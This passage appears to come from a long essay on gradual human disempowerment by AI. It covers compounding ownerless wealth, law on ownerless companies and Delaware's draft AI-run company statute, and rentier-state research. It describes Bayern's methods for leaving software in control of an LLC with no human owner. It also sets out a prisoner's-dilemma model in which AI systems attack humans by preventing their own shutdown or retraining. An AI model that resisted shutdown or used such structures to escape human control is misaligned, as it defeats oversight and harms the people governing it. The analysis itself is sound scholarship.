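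As an illustration, suppose assets without human beneficiaries start at 1 percent of all wealth. They earn 10 percent a year and reinvest all of it. Human owners also earn 10 percent, but they consume 4 points of it, so their wealth grows at 6 percent. The two shares are equal when

0.01 × 1.10^t = 0.99 × 1.06^t,

which gives

t = ln(99) / ln(1.10/1.06) ≈ 124 years.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

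| Change to the example | Years until the shares are equal |
|---|---|
| None | 124 |
| Non-human assets start at 0.1 percent | 186 |
| Non-human assets start at 5 percent | 79 |
| People consume only 1 point of their return | 503 |
| People give 0.25 percent of their wealth to the non-human assets each year | 69 |
| Everyone earns 30 percent, and people consume 12 points of it | 47 |
| Non-human assets must spend 5 percent of their value each year | Never |

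Nobody has to be cheated for this to happen, and people don't become poor. In the original example, human wealth after 124 years would be about 1,370 times its starting level. This displacement is relative, and it would become absolute only if something else went wrong, for instance if the non-human owners bid up the price of land and energy faster than human wealth grew. Human consumption would also fall from about 40 percent of all income to 20 percent, with investment making up the rest, so more and more of the economy would resemble the steel and robot companies.

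Lower returns would have the same effect as higher spending. If people saved everything but earned 6 percent while AI-run funds earned 10 percent, the shares would also be equal after 124 years. This makes the *Gradual Disempowerment* comment more plausible, although a lasting gap of 4 percentage points is a strong assumption.

The last row of the table may explain why nonprofits haven't taken over the stock market. American law generally requires private foundations to spend about 5 percent of their assets a year, which is as much as many of them can expect to earn after inflation. Trammell and Patel argue that this requirement would become almost meaningless if automation pushed returns to many times that level. In the example where everyone earns 30 percent, a 5 percent spending rule would only delay the crossover from 47 years to 80. Trammell and Patel also expect rich families to use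 trusts, and perhaps AI trustees, to prevent their heirs from squandering the money, which heirs have done fairly consistently until now.

### Owners who never die

Societies have dealt with owners that never die. In medieval England, a landowner's heir owed a payment to the lord above him when he inherited, and if there was no heir, the lord got the land back. A monastery never died, so when land passed to one, the lord lost both forever. Magna Carta, as reissued in 1217, restricted some of these gifts. In 1279 Edward I went further with the Statute of Mortmain (from the French for "dead hand"), which let lords seize land that people transferred to religious houses.

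The law didn't stop the transfers, because the Crown began to sell exemptions. Monasteries still owned a large part of England when Henry VIII, who wanted their land, ended the problem by closing them and taking it by force between 1536 and 1540. English rulers had noticed the problem more than three centuries earlier, largely because it was costing them and their barons money.

Families also tried to control property after its owners died. From 1682 English judges developed the rule against perpetuities, which roughly required a gift to take effect no later than 21 years after the death of somebody who was alive when the giver made it. Peter Thellusson, a rich London merchant who died in 1797, stayed within the rule and came close to carrying out the reinvestment example. He left about £600,000 to accumulate until all the sons and grandsons living at his death had died. The last of them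 died in 1856, by which time the money would have grown about eighteenfold at 5 percent a year.

Parliament was so alarmed by how large Thellusson's fortune might grow that in 1800 it restricted how long anyone could let a fortune accumulate, though too late to affect his will. Lawsuits and poor management then consumed so much of the money that his heirs received little more than the sum he had left. This is mildly reassuring about human trustees, who lose money in many ways, but an AI trustee might lose much less.

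Some American states have since abandoned the rule against perpetuities. South Dakota abolished it in 1983, and after a federal tax change in 1986 made very long trusts more attractive, other states competed to attract them. Delaware abolished the rule for most kinds of property in 1995. The legal scholars Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach estimated in 2005 that about $100 billion had moved to states that had abolished the rule. England kept a limit but changed it in 2009 to a fixed 125 years, one year longer than it takes for people to lose their majority in the reinvestment example.

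These trusts have human beneficiaries, even if some won't be born for centuries. Foundation-owned companies are a closer precedent, because a foundation has no owners. They are common in Denmark, where foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation gives large sums to scientific research, but it also reinvests. In 2024 its investment company bought Catalent, an American drug manufacturer, for $16.5 billion. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in 2018 that Danish foundation-owned companies borrow less, keep their managers longer and survive longer than other companies.

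So companies can do very well for generations with no human owner entitled to most of their profits. Danes seem comfortable with this and have had little reason to object, since people sit on the foundations' boards and the money mostly supports things people value, such as medical research. If AI agents took over those seats, the companies could remain just as profitable, but the agents might not care about medicine.

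The United States was much stricter. In 1969 Congress generally limited a private foundation and its insiders to 20 percent of a company's voting shares, because it worried that rich families were using foundations to avoid tax while keeping control of their companies. The same law introduced the spending requirement. It shows that a democracy can restrain owners who never die, without military force, while those owners are still a small part of the economy.

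Trammell and Patel suggest a similar minimum-spending rule for individuals, to stop the most determined savers from outgrowing everyone else. A government could also apply one to assets without human beneficiaries, and set the minimum as a fraction of returns so that the rule still worked if growth sped up. It would be difficult to keep the assets where the rule applies. Lawyers moved $100 billion between American states so that trusts could last longer, and a fund run by AI agents could probably move its assets much faster.

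## Whether law could bind AI-run companies as it binds ordinary ones

Spending rules for foundations work because a foundation can't ignore the state that registered it. Corporations depend on the law in the same way. Hanson would rather humans and robots share laws than share values, and he expects law to restrain AI-run ventures too.

*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026. An AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. If Luna cheated a supplier, the supplier couldn't sue Luna, because Luna isn't a legal person, but could sue the business that put it in charge. *AI and the Law Series overview*, by the New York law firm Wilk Auslander, reports that courts have consistently held the organisation that deploys an AI responsible for it. In 2024, for example, a Canadian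 tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave wrong advice about bereavement fares. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

That answer works while an ordinary company with human directors is responsible for the software. It is less clear what the law could do to a company in which no human decides anything.

### Punishing a company with nobody inside

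The law has several ways to hold a corporation accountable, even if a corporation has "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked", as the eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor Edward Thurlow reputedly complained.

- **Registration.** A company exists because an official entered it in a register, and the official can remove it, for instance if it stops paying its annual tax. When a British company leaves the register, the Crown takes whatever property it still has.
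- **Assets.** A court can freeze a company's bank account or sell its buildings to pay the people it has harmed.
- **Dissolution.** A court can order a company to close. Sometimes a conviction is enough. A jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 of obstructing the investigation into Enron, and the firm, which employed about 28,000 people in the United States, collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later.
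- **People.** Courts can fine or imprison the humans responsible. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, received a sentence of more than eleven years.

The first three don't depend on who makes the decisions. A bank can freeze an AI-run company's account as easily as anyone else's. These three may even deter an AI agent well, since an agent that aims to maximise profit would treat a fine as a cost and might estimate it more carefully than a human manager would.

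But a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose an illegal scheme would gain it an amount G, and the authorities would catch it with probability p. A fine of F deters the scheme if pF is greater than G. If the company's assets, A, are smaller than the fine, it can lose only A, so deterrence requires

pA > G.

If a scheme would bring an AI-run company $50,000 and the chance of getting caught is 20 percent, a fine can deter the company only if it has at least $250,000 to lose. If it has only $100,000, the expected penalty is $20,000, and the scheme is worth trying however large a fine the law threatens. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell. Ordinary companies have it too, but the threat of prison makes up for much of it, because an executive can be imprisoned even when her company has no money. That threat is missing if no human made the decision.

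The law could still punish a human who didn't make the decision. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rat-contaminated food in a Baltimore warehouse. Park had told subordinates to deal with the rats, but he had the authority to make sure they did. His fine was only $250. Applying the same principle to an AI-run company would give somebody a strong reason to supervise the agents, provided the penalty was large enough and that person could stop them.

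### Human directors and companies without owners

Many countries already require companies to have a human who can be held responsible. Every director of a Delaware corporation must be a human being. Germany has a similar rule for company managers, and a British company needs at least one human director.

These rules do more to ensure that someone is named on a form than that the named person has control. In the 1990s the few hundred residents of Sark, one of the Channel Islands, held an estimated 15,000 company directorships between them, mostly so that the real owners could avoid tax or publicity. Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, argues that the law could instead recognise an advanced AI as a person in its own right, which could then serve as a director or manager.

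A company controlled by software may not have to wait for that. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that existing law already allowed one. His method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, an American form whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules themselves in an operating agreement. An LLC needs no board of directors. The first route has four steps:

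1. A woman sets up an LLC with herself as the only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC must do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. She transfers money to the LLC, and perhaps the software and the computers it runs on.
4. She resigns as a member. The LLC now has no owner, and its operating agreement still requires it to follow the software.

The software still isn't a legal person, but it controls a company, which is one. Through the company it can in effect own property, make contracts and sue, although no legislature ever voted to allow this.

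The dispute is mostly about the last step. A model law that many states have adopted dissolves an LLC after ninety consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that an operating agreement can override, because the law lists the provisions that members can't change and this one isn't on the list. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that the statutes as a whole rest on the assumption that a company has members, and that courts wouldn't accept such a literal reading. Scherer is probably right about the courts. Delaware's LLC law is also stricter, since it dissolves a company with no members unless somebody soon joins. But even if a company were dissolved after ninety days, software that can move money in seconds could do a lot in that time.

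The second route avoids the problem by ensuring that each company always has a member. The woman sets up two LLCs, A and B, and puts the same software in charge of both. She then transfers her membership of A to B and her membership of B to A. Each company is now the other's only owner, so no human owns either. Two Delaware corporations couldn't usefully do this, because a corporation can't vote the shares of a parent that controls it, but LLC laws generally contain no such rule. A judge could still decide the arrangement was a sham. No court seems to have ruled on either route.

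In both of Bayern's routes, a person puts up the first money, as Alexander thought someone must, and then gives up ownership. Some people would do this as a stunt, much as somebody in 2023 gave an early AI agent the goal of destroying humanity and posted the results on YouTube. Others might want their money to keep serving a cause after they die, as Peter Thellusson wanted his to keep growing.

### LoPucki's warning

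Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted Bayern's reasoning. On that basis, he argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that companies without human controllers would be more dangerous than companies with them, and would at first do best in crime and terrorism.

Human criminals have weaknesses the police can exploit. The members of a fraud ring fear prison, fall out with one another and testify in return for shorter sentences. A company run entirely by software has no members to arrest and no employees with scruples, and anyone with a copy of the software can set up another one cheaply. Unlike software alone, it also has a legal name under which it can trade with people who don't know what they are dealing with.

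LoPucki doubted that governments could stop this. Companies can move their registration from one state or country to another, and many governments don't know who controls the companies they register. Governments also compete for registration fees, so one that cracks down may lose companies to one that doesn't. The United States has since made it harder to find out who controls a company. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring most small companies to report their beneficial owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

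He gives less weight to the obstacles a criminal company would face outside the companies register. American banks have to identify a human who controls each company that opens an account, and a landlord or supplier may want to meet somebody. Cryptocurrency removes part of this difficulty. Human fraudsters can already use AI agents and shell companies, so an ownerless company adds a new danger mainly when no human is left who could be caught or have a change of mind.

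### Rights as a way to keep the peace

LoPucki wanted to prevent software from controlling companies. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems contract and property rights, because they think withholding those rights could be more dangerous. Their argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

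In this example, humans and a group of capable AI systems want different things, and each side can leave the other alone or attack. Humans attack by shutting the systems down or retraining them to want something else, and the AI systems attack by making sure that humans can never do either. The payoffs below are illustrative, and only their order matters. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff.

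| | AI systems keep the peace | AI systems attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI systems don't attack, humans get a payoff of 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI systems do attack, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. Humans therefore do better by attacking in both cases, and so do the AI systems. Both attack and get 1, although each would have got 3 if neither had attacked. A treaty wouldn't help, because no court could make either side keep it.

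Salib and Goldstein don't think a right not to be switched off would solve this on its own, since humans would still gain by breaking their promise. They propose making trade possible by giving AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue when somebody breaks one. An AI system could then translate a manual for a company and go to court if the company refused to pay. Each deal would be small enough for a court to handle. As the deals accumulated, humans and AI systems would both have more to lose from a war.

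Let T be what each side gains from trade as long as both keep the peace. Peace is now worth 3 + T, and attacking a peaceful partner is still worth 5, so neither side gains by attacking first if

3 + T > 5, which means T > 2.

If T is 4, each side gets 7 from peace and would give up 2 by attacking.

Even with trade, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, which gets it a payoff of 1 instead of 0. War is no longer the only stable outcome, but it is still stable alongside peace, and the result depends on what each side expects. If this is how things would go, the time to grant such rights is before either side is convinced that the other will attack.

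The main objection is that T, the gain from trade, won't stay above 2 for both sides. Humans might gain enormously from trading with AI systems that can cure diseases, but the AI systems' choice depends on what they gain from humans. If that falls to 0.5, they get 3.5 from peace and 5 from attacking, even if humans still gain 40. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, but the gains can be real and still too small to matter, as with the translator whose hour is worth 40 cents. The payoff from attacking might also grow as AI systems get stronger, so keeping the peace would require larger gains from trade.

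Trade also needs courts that both sides obey. As long as the police can seize an AI system's money, courts can protect even people who have nothing to sell, as in Thompson's first model. Once the police can't, a contract protects people only to the extent that breaking it would destroy future trade. The bargain is therefore strongest while humans are both useful and powerful, which is also when they need it least. It could still be worth making if it got people safely through a few dangerous years and gave them time to learn how to build AI they could trust.

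Legal rights for AI systems that made a violent takeover less likely could also speed up relative displacement. An AI system that owned property and reinvested nearly everything it earned could outgrow human owners, just as a small fund can.

LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* describes nearly the opposite arrangement, in which AI agents would have legal duties even if they had no rights. An agent that helped to fix prices would then have broken competition law itself. It would own nothing that a court could take, so a fine couldn't deter it. The duties are meant to give agents designed to obey the law some law that applies to them. This avoids creating a new class of owners, but it depends on developers being able to build agents that reliably follow the law, and it gives agents that break the law no reason to comply.

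### Which AI did it?

To enforce a contract or a duty, a court has to know who is bound by it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers a case in which AI agents commit crimes on a computer network while their user is at best vaguely aware of it. A court could blame the user or one of several developers, but first it would have to work out which AI did what. This could be harder than identifying an employee who stole, because an agent might have run as a thousand copies, and the one that committed the theft might no longer exist.

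The article divides the problem into "thin" and "thick" identity. Thin identity connects an AI's actions to the human behind it, so that the law can hold somebody accountable. Thick identity separates the agents from one another and sorts them into lasting units with reasonably stable goals. The law needs thick identity when humans can't fully control their agents and it has to influence the agents directly, because fining one copy is pointless if a different one will make the next decision.

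The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal person that humans would own and AI agents would run. Because every A-corp would have a human owner, anyone it harmed could trace its actions to a person, which would address the problem of thin identity.

Thick identity is supposed to emerge without anyone having to define it. Suppose an A-corp that runs a delivery business has $2 million and a contract for computing power. The agents in control have a reason to keep out any agent that would spend the money on something else, and to remove copies whose mistakes lead to lawsuits. Over time the A-corp should behave like a single agent with consistent goals, even if the software inside it keeps changing. A court could then treat the A-corp much as it treats Boeing, without having to know which employee did what.

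The A-corp is a good use of the corporate precedent, because corporate law already solved a similar problem by treating a changing group of people as one person. It would do some good even if the agents didn't care about its money, since an A-corp that kept losing lawsuits would run out of funds and couldn't rent the computers it needed. But the same agents might then reappear in a new one. People already do this with phoenix companies, which go bankrupt owing money and reopen under another name, and software could do it much faster. To prevent this, registrars would have to identify the agents behind each application, which the A-corp was supposed to make unnecessary.

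A human can also own a company without controlling it, as the Pennsylvania Railroad's shareholders did. The owner of an A-corp would at least receive its profits, so human ownership protects her from being displaced as an owner, but it does little for people who own no A-corps.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware, where almost 2.3 million businesses are registered, may test something similar. Delaware News reported that a resolution had instructed the state's AI Commission to draft legislation by January 2026. The resulting draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), is dated 2 June and would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). AICs could operate for a limited time in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials can waive some of the usual rules.

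| Subject | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Admission | A committee of ten voting members decides, normally within 30 days. The applicant must describe the risks and swear that it can shut down its AI agent. |
| Capital | The AIC's assets must exceed its debts by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash. The Secretary of State sets the minimum. |
| Logging | The agent must document every action in a signed record. The owner must keep the AIC's records, including the agent's inputs and outputs, for two years after the trial. |
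| Disclosure | Before dealing with anyone, the AIC must reveal who owns it, that the owner has a liability shield, that Delaware doesn't endorse it, when the trial ends and where to complain. |
| Suspension | The Secretary of State can suspend the trial immediately and order the AIC to dissolve, on reasonable grounds to believe that the owner is breaking the rules or is about to. |
| Expiry | Each trial lasts up to 24 months. The sandbox closes 30 months after it opens, and the whole law lapses 36 months after enactment. |

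The draft reverses the rule about human directors by requiring an AI agent to manage the AIC. If the company loses its agent, the owner must run it temporarily and appoint another within 30 days. A court can dissolve an AIC that has gone 30 days without an agent.

Several provisions address the problem of punishing a company with no people in it. The capital requirement puts money at stake, although nobody yet knows how much. Because many offences require knowledge or intent, the draft also sets out how to prove what an AI knew or intended. It presumes that an agent knows any fact it holds or can derive from its training, and that it intended any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. A victim therefore wouldn't need an expert to interpret the inside of a neural network. The presumption of knowledge would be very broad for an agent trained on a large part of the internet.

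The power of suspension works much faster than any power Parliament had over the East India Company. The Secretary of State doesn't have to wait for a court or even for harm to occur. An owner can appeal only to the committee, which the Secretary chairs. Judges can't review the committee's decisions on appeals or its choice of applicants, and applicants' records are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. Officials could act quickly against a bad AIC, but outsiders would find it hard to learn whether they were doing so.

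Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, describes the plan as giving an AI agent its own legal entity, but the agent would have less independence than this suggests. The AIC would own the property and would itself belong to a single owner, who could dissolve it at any time. Only the owner could start a lawsuit in the AIC's name. The draft's principal author, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told the news site Spotlight Delaware that AI agents might file lawsuits, which is hard to reconcile with that provision. The AIC is thus closer to the A-corp than to the rights that Salib and Goldstein want, since an AI that can't go to court without its owner's agreement has no reliable way to enforce promises made to it, especially those made by the owner.

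The trials may also be narrower than the publicity suggests. The draft lets an AIC test its business only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. If the draft is read literally, an AIC could sell to a restaurant but not to individual customers, so Luna's shop couldn't take part.

The draft blocks both of Bayern's routes in their simple form, because an AIC that loses its owner dissolves and one AIC can't own another. But an ordinary Delaware LLC can own an AIC, and the draft doesn't expressly prevent that AIC from owning the LLC. The two would then own each other, as in Bayern's circle, but one would be an ordinary company. The committee would presumably refuse an applicant that proposed this, and any representative the owner names to act for it must be a living human. Expressly requiring a human beneficial owner would be safer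 than relying on the committee to notice the arrangement.

### The price of supervision

The owner's liability shield has attracted the most criticism. An owner isn't responsible for what an AIC does if the company had adequate capital at the time. The shield doesn't apply if the owner used the company for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking, or should have known that it was acting outside its stated purpose. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers the shield too generous and poorly justified.

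Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports the opposite doubt from Ann Lipton, another law professor, who questions whether an AIC would give its owner the intended protection. The Delaware General Assembly draft provides grounds for this doubt. Suppose an AIC with $100,000 causes $1 million of damage. The section on liability appears to leave the owner with nothing more to pay. But another section requires the owner to keep adding money until the AIC's assets exceed its debts, and a third lets creditors enforce that requirement. On that reading, the owner owes at least another $900,000, and the shield protects very little. The drafters can't have intended this, since they describe the shield as the reason to take part. A separate clause preserves the owner's liability under other laws for the owner's own conduct, so a victim might also sue the owner for choosing an agent carelessly.

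Under the creditors' reading, the AIC would be a much better safeguard. Owners would have to pay for the damage their agents did, so they would have a reason to choose careful agents and buy insurance. But fewer owners would apply.

The people promoting the AIC also have something to gain from it. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) presents the case in favour. John Nay is the chief executive of Norm Ai, which builds AI for legal and compliance work and leads the public-private partnership developing the plan. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would chair the committee and could suspend an AIC. Spotlight Delaware reports that she told a meeting in June that a new kind of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Company taxes and fees already bring in more than $2 billion a year,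 about a third of the state's revenue. LoPucki worried about this competition for fees, which gives the regulator a reason to want the trial to succeed.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business whether or not the law provides for them. If the United States doesn't give them a legal way to operate, they say, the agents will move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. In Delaware, an AIC would be visible and have money that a victim could claim. The argument is reasonable up to a point, since a registered company with a log is easier to sue than an anonymous program. But the agents most likely to cause serious harm are also the least likely to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General.

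Quinn reported on 19 November 2026 that nobody had introduced the draft plan in the General Assembly, and legislators expect to consider it in 2027. It would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house, because it imposes a tax. On 26 October James Comer, the Republican who chairs the Oversight Committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. He warned that his investigation could lead to a federal law restricting what states do with AI. Federal law could stop companies from escaping one state's rules by registering in another, as it did with Standard Oil.

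Even if the draft passes, nobody will have to use it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez themselves note that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an AI agent from running an ordinary company. An owner who finds Delaware's logs and capital rules too expensive can form an LLC, sign whatever needs a human signature and let the agents do the rest. Unless the law also requires AI-run companies to register as such, Delaware can supervise only the owners who think the shield is worth the trouble.

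## Whether states would still need their citizens

Delaware relies heavily on taxes and fees from companies, most of which do little business there. It is a democracy, but it has to keep those companies happy. In March 2025, after Tesla and several others moved their registration elsewhere, its legislature made it harder for shareholders to sue a company's controlling owner.

The law protects people from corporations only if the state that makes the law answers to people. One influential explanation is that states answer to people because they have needed their money, military service and cooperation. If that is right, AI agents could weaken people's influence over governments as well as companies.

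### Taxes, soldiers and consent

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers built states largely to fight wars. Wars required men, money and supplies, which rulers had to get from their subjects. Taking them by force was expensive and provoked revolts, so rulers often bargained instead. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, until a war with the Scots left him unable to pay his army. He had to summon Parliament in 1640, and it soon made him accept regular parliaments and give up taxes it had not approved.

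As armies grew, rulers had to bargain with more people. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and to most women over 30. About two in five of those men had previously lacked the vote, and many of the new voters were soldiers. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men for the Vietnam War who were too young to vote.

Margaret Levi, a political scientist, asked in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) why people pay taxes. No government can afford to force everyone to pay. A tax office that can investigate one household in a hundred can cope with the few who refuse if nearly everyone pays willingly, but not if half the country stops paying. Levi called the usual arrangement "quasi-voluntary compliance". People pay if they trust the government to keep its side of the bargain and believe others are paying too, although anyone who refuses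 risks punishment. A ruler may therefore raise more money by giving taxpayers a say in how to spend it.

Rulers didn't always have to bargain. Tilly described how Russia's tsars relied much more on coercion, filling their armies with serfs who got no political rights in return. The essay *Forging a New AGI Social Contract* also connects people's rights to their economic contribution. It drew a similar objection, and its author agreed that feudalism complicates the argument. As with slavery, being needed helped people only if they could refuse. Rights also spread for other reasons. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when it was at peace and had no plans to conscript them.

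### A state that runs on machines

Kulveit and colleagues apply this account to AI. They expect a state to need its citizens less if it can tax AI profits instead of wages and use machines instead of police officers, soldiers and officials.

Taxes on workers now pay for much of what governments do. Social security contributions and personal income tax each supply roughly a quarter of tax revenue in the average OECD country, and most of that comes from wages. In the European Union, taxes on labour make up about half of tax revenue, according to the European Commission. In the United States, individual income tax and payroll taxes brought in about 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024, though part of the income tax was on investment income.

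Taxes on company profits supplied only 11.5 percent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, according to Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays about AI and political power. Taxes on consumption bring in nearly a third, but people mostly pay those out of their wages. If wages disappeared and people lived on payments from the state, a sales tax would only return some of the state's own money to it.

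A government also needs armed people who will obey it. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power and planned to have an elite KGB unit storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Automated forces might not refuse, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it began. Even a government that didn't want to oppress anyone might automate its army for fear that a rival would do so first.

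Kulveit and colleagues add that redistribution could make people's political position worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen a generous income. If it then stopped paying people who joined a protest, they would lose their whole income, while the government would lose no tax revenue or labor. Today it would lose both if it impoverished its workers. The payments might still be far better than the alternative, but they would give the state power over people whose work and taxes it no longer needed.

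### Governments that live on oil

No state has relied on AI profits for its revenue, but some have relied on oil. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets much of its revenue from a source that needs few workers, such as oil exports, rather than from taxing its people. Saudi Arabia's government gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil.

The political scientist Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether such states are less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country from 0 to 10 for democracy and related the score to its exports five years earlier. His main result was

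democracy score = −0.0346 × oil − 0.0459 × minerals + other factors,

where oil (which includes gas and coal) and minerals are exports as a percentage of GDP. The other factors include average income, the Muslim share of the population and how democratic the country already was. Angola's fuel exports were worth 45 percent of its GDP, so the equation implies that oil cost it about 1.5 points.

Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This fits the theory, since farming employs many people, who receive most of the money. But when Ross controlled for each government's revenue from ordinary taxes, the effect of oil shrank by only 17 percent. So only a small part of oil's effect seems to come from untaxed citizens' lack of interest in holding governments to account. Ross counted taxes on company profits as ordinary taxes, so his result can't show how a government funded mainly by taxes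 on profits would behave.

Oil-rich governments spent more on their armed forces, but those forces didn't make up a larger share of the workforce. They could buy better weapons but still needed soldiers to use them.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the whole finding. Oil producers differ from other countries in history, culture and much else, so comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark can't isolate the effect of oil. Ross had reported in a footnote that his oil result lost statistical significance once he controlled for each country's fixed characteristics.

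Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over time, with data going back as far as 1800. In a 2007 draft, they illustrated the method by comparing Venezuela, which found oil in 1917, with its neighbour Colombia, which had very little. The two had been a single country until 1830, and both were poor and authoritarian when Venezuela found oil. Both returned to elected civilian government in 1958, although Colombia should have become democratic much sooner if oil entrenches dictators. The published study examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource wealth rose, democracy tended to fall in eight of them and rise in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26.

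Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the effect begins around 1980. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often as the larger producers. They also objected that the published study's country-by-country analysis had compared each oil state only with its own past. Many of these states had become more democratic, but countries without oil had democratised further and faster.

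A plausible explanation for the timing is that foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry. By one estimate, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent in 1974. Lall, who used statistical methods to fill in missing data, also found an effect only after the nationalisations.

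Andersen and Ross are more convincing about recent decades, although they chose where to split the data after seeing Haber and Menaldo's results. But the effect they found is modest. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score, on a 0-to-100 scale, by 1 point over five years when they split the data at 1980, and by 4.7 points when they split it at 1984.

If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters whether governments or companies receive the profits. AI profits now go mainly to companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s, so governments don't yet have the kind of income that seems to have protected oil-rich rulers. Heavier taxes on AI companies would give governments that income, even if legislators introduced the taxes to help people who had lost their jobs.

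The best evidence that governments respond to needing people again comes from countries whose oil is running out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries before and after their oil production peaked. Democracy scores showed no unusual trend before the peak. Fifteen years after it, they had risen by about 9 percentage points more than the general trend, or 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell, and protests and competitive elections became more common. Other events could explain the change in some of these countries, but it is hard to think of one that would have followed the peak in so many.

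AI income is unlikely to run out in the same way, so a government that had stopped needing its citizens might never need them again.

Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative association that varied considerably by region and institutions. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, think the field may be further from a consensus than it was a decade or more earlier. The narrower claim that oil helps existing dictators stay in power has better support. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, found that windfalls had no effect on the political system in democracies.

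### What Norway had before the oil

Norway is the usual example of a democracy that handled a windfall well. It gets about 30 percent of its government revenue from oil. It puts the money into a fund that was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, and lets the government spend only a small part of the fund each year.

Norway had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969. The economist Steinar Holden, who advised its finance ministry, points out that Norway already had capable officials, little corruption, working courts and a press that watched them all. It was also fairly rich, so its politicians had less reason to spend the money quickly. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, a study of twelve countries, found that oil usually harmed democracy in the long run, but not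 in countries that were already highly democratic.

Countries differ in so many ways that it is hard to be sure institutions made the difference. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, reduced this problem by comparing about 950 municipalities in Brazil. Under a 1997 law, coastal municipalities receive royalties from offshore oil according to a formula based on geography, population and the oil price. Mayors can't influence any of these, and the drilling happens too far out to affect the local economy. The money helped mayors get re-elected only where institutions such as courts and auditors were weak. There, mayors hired more public employees and spent more on their campaigns.

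Strong institutions can probably keep a government accountable after it gains a large income that doesn't come from its citizens. A rich democracy that begins to rely on AI profits would therefore resemble Norway more than Angola.

But Norway still needs its citizens, who pay most of its other taxes, staff its hospitals and ministries, and serve in its army, which conscripts both men and women. The auditors and judges who restrained Brazil's mayors were people too. Norway shows that democracy can survive when the state has plenty of other money, but not whether it would survive if the state could also do without its people's work.

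### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine call the danger the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" associated with oil. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because they can threaten the powerful, by voting or by revolt. AI that replaced workers would remove the first reason and could weaken the second.

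The curse would not require anyone to be cruel. Drago and Laine argue that even if parents always prefer human teachers, teaching jobs will depend on someone paying for the schools. A government that taxes workers gets back some of its spending on education when the pupils grow up and earn more, but one that taxes AI companies might get a better return from another power station. They also expect that a country that paid its citizens a generous income from AI taxes would risk falling behind rivals that invested the money in more AI.

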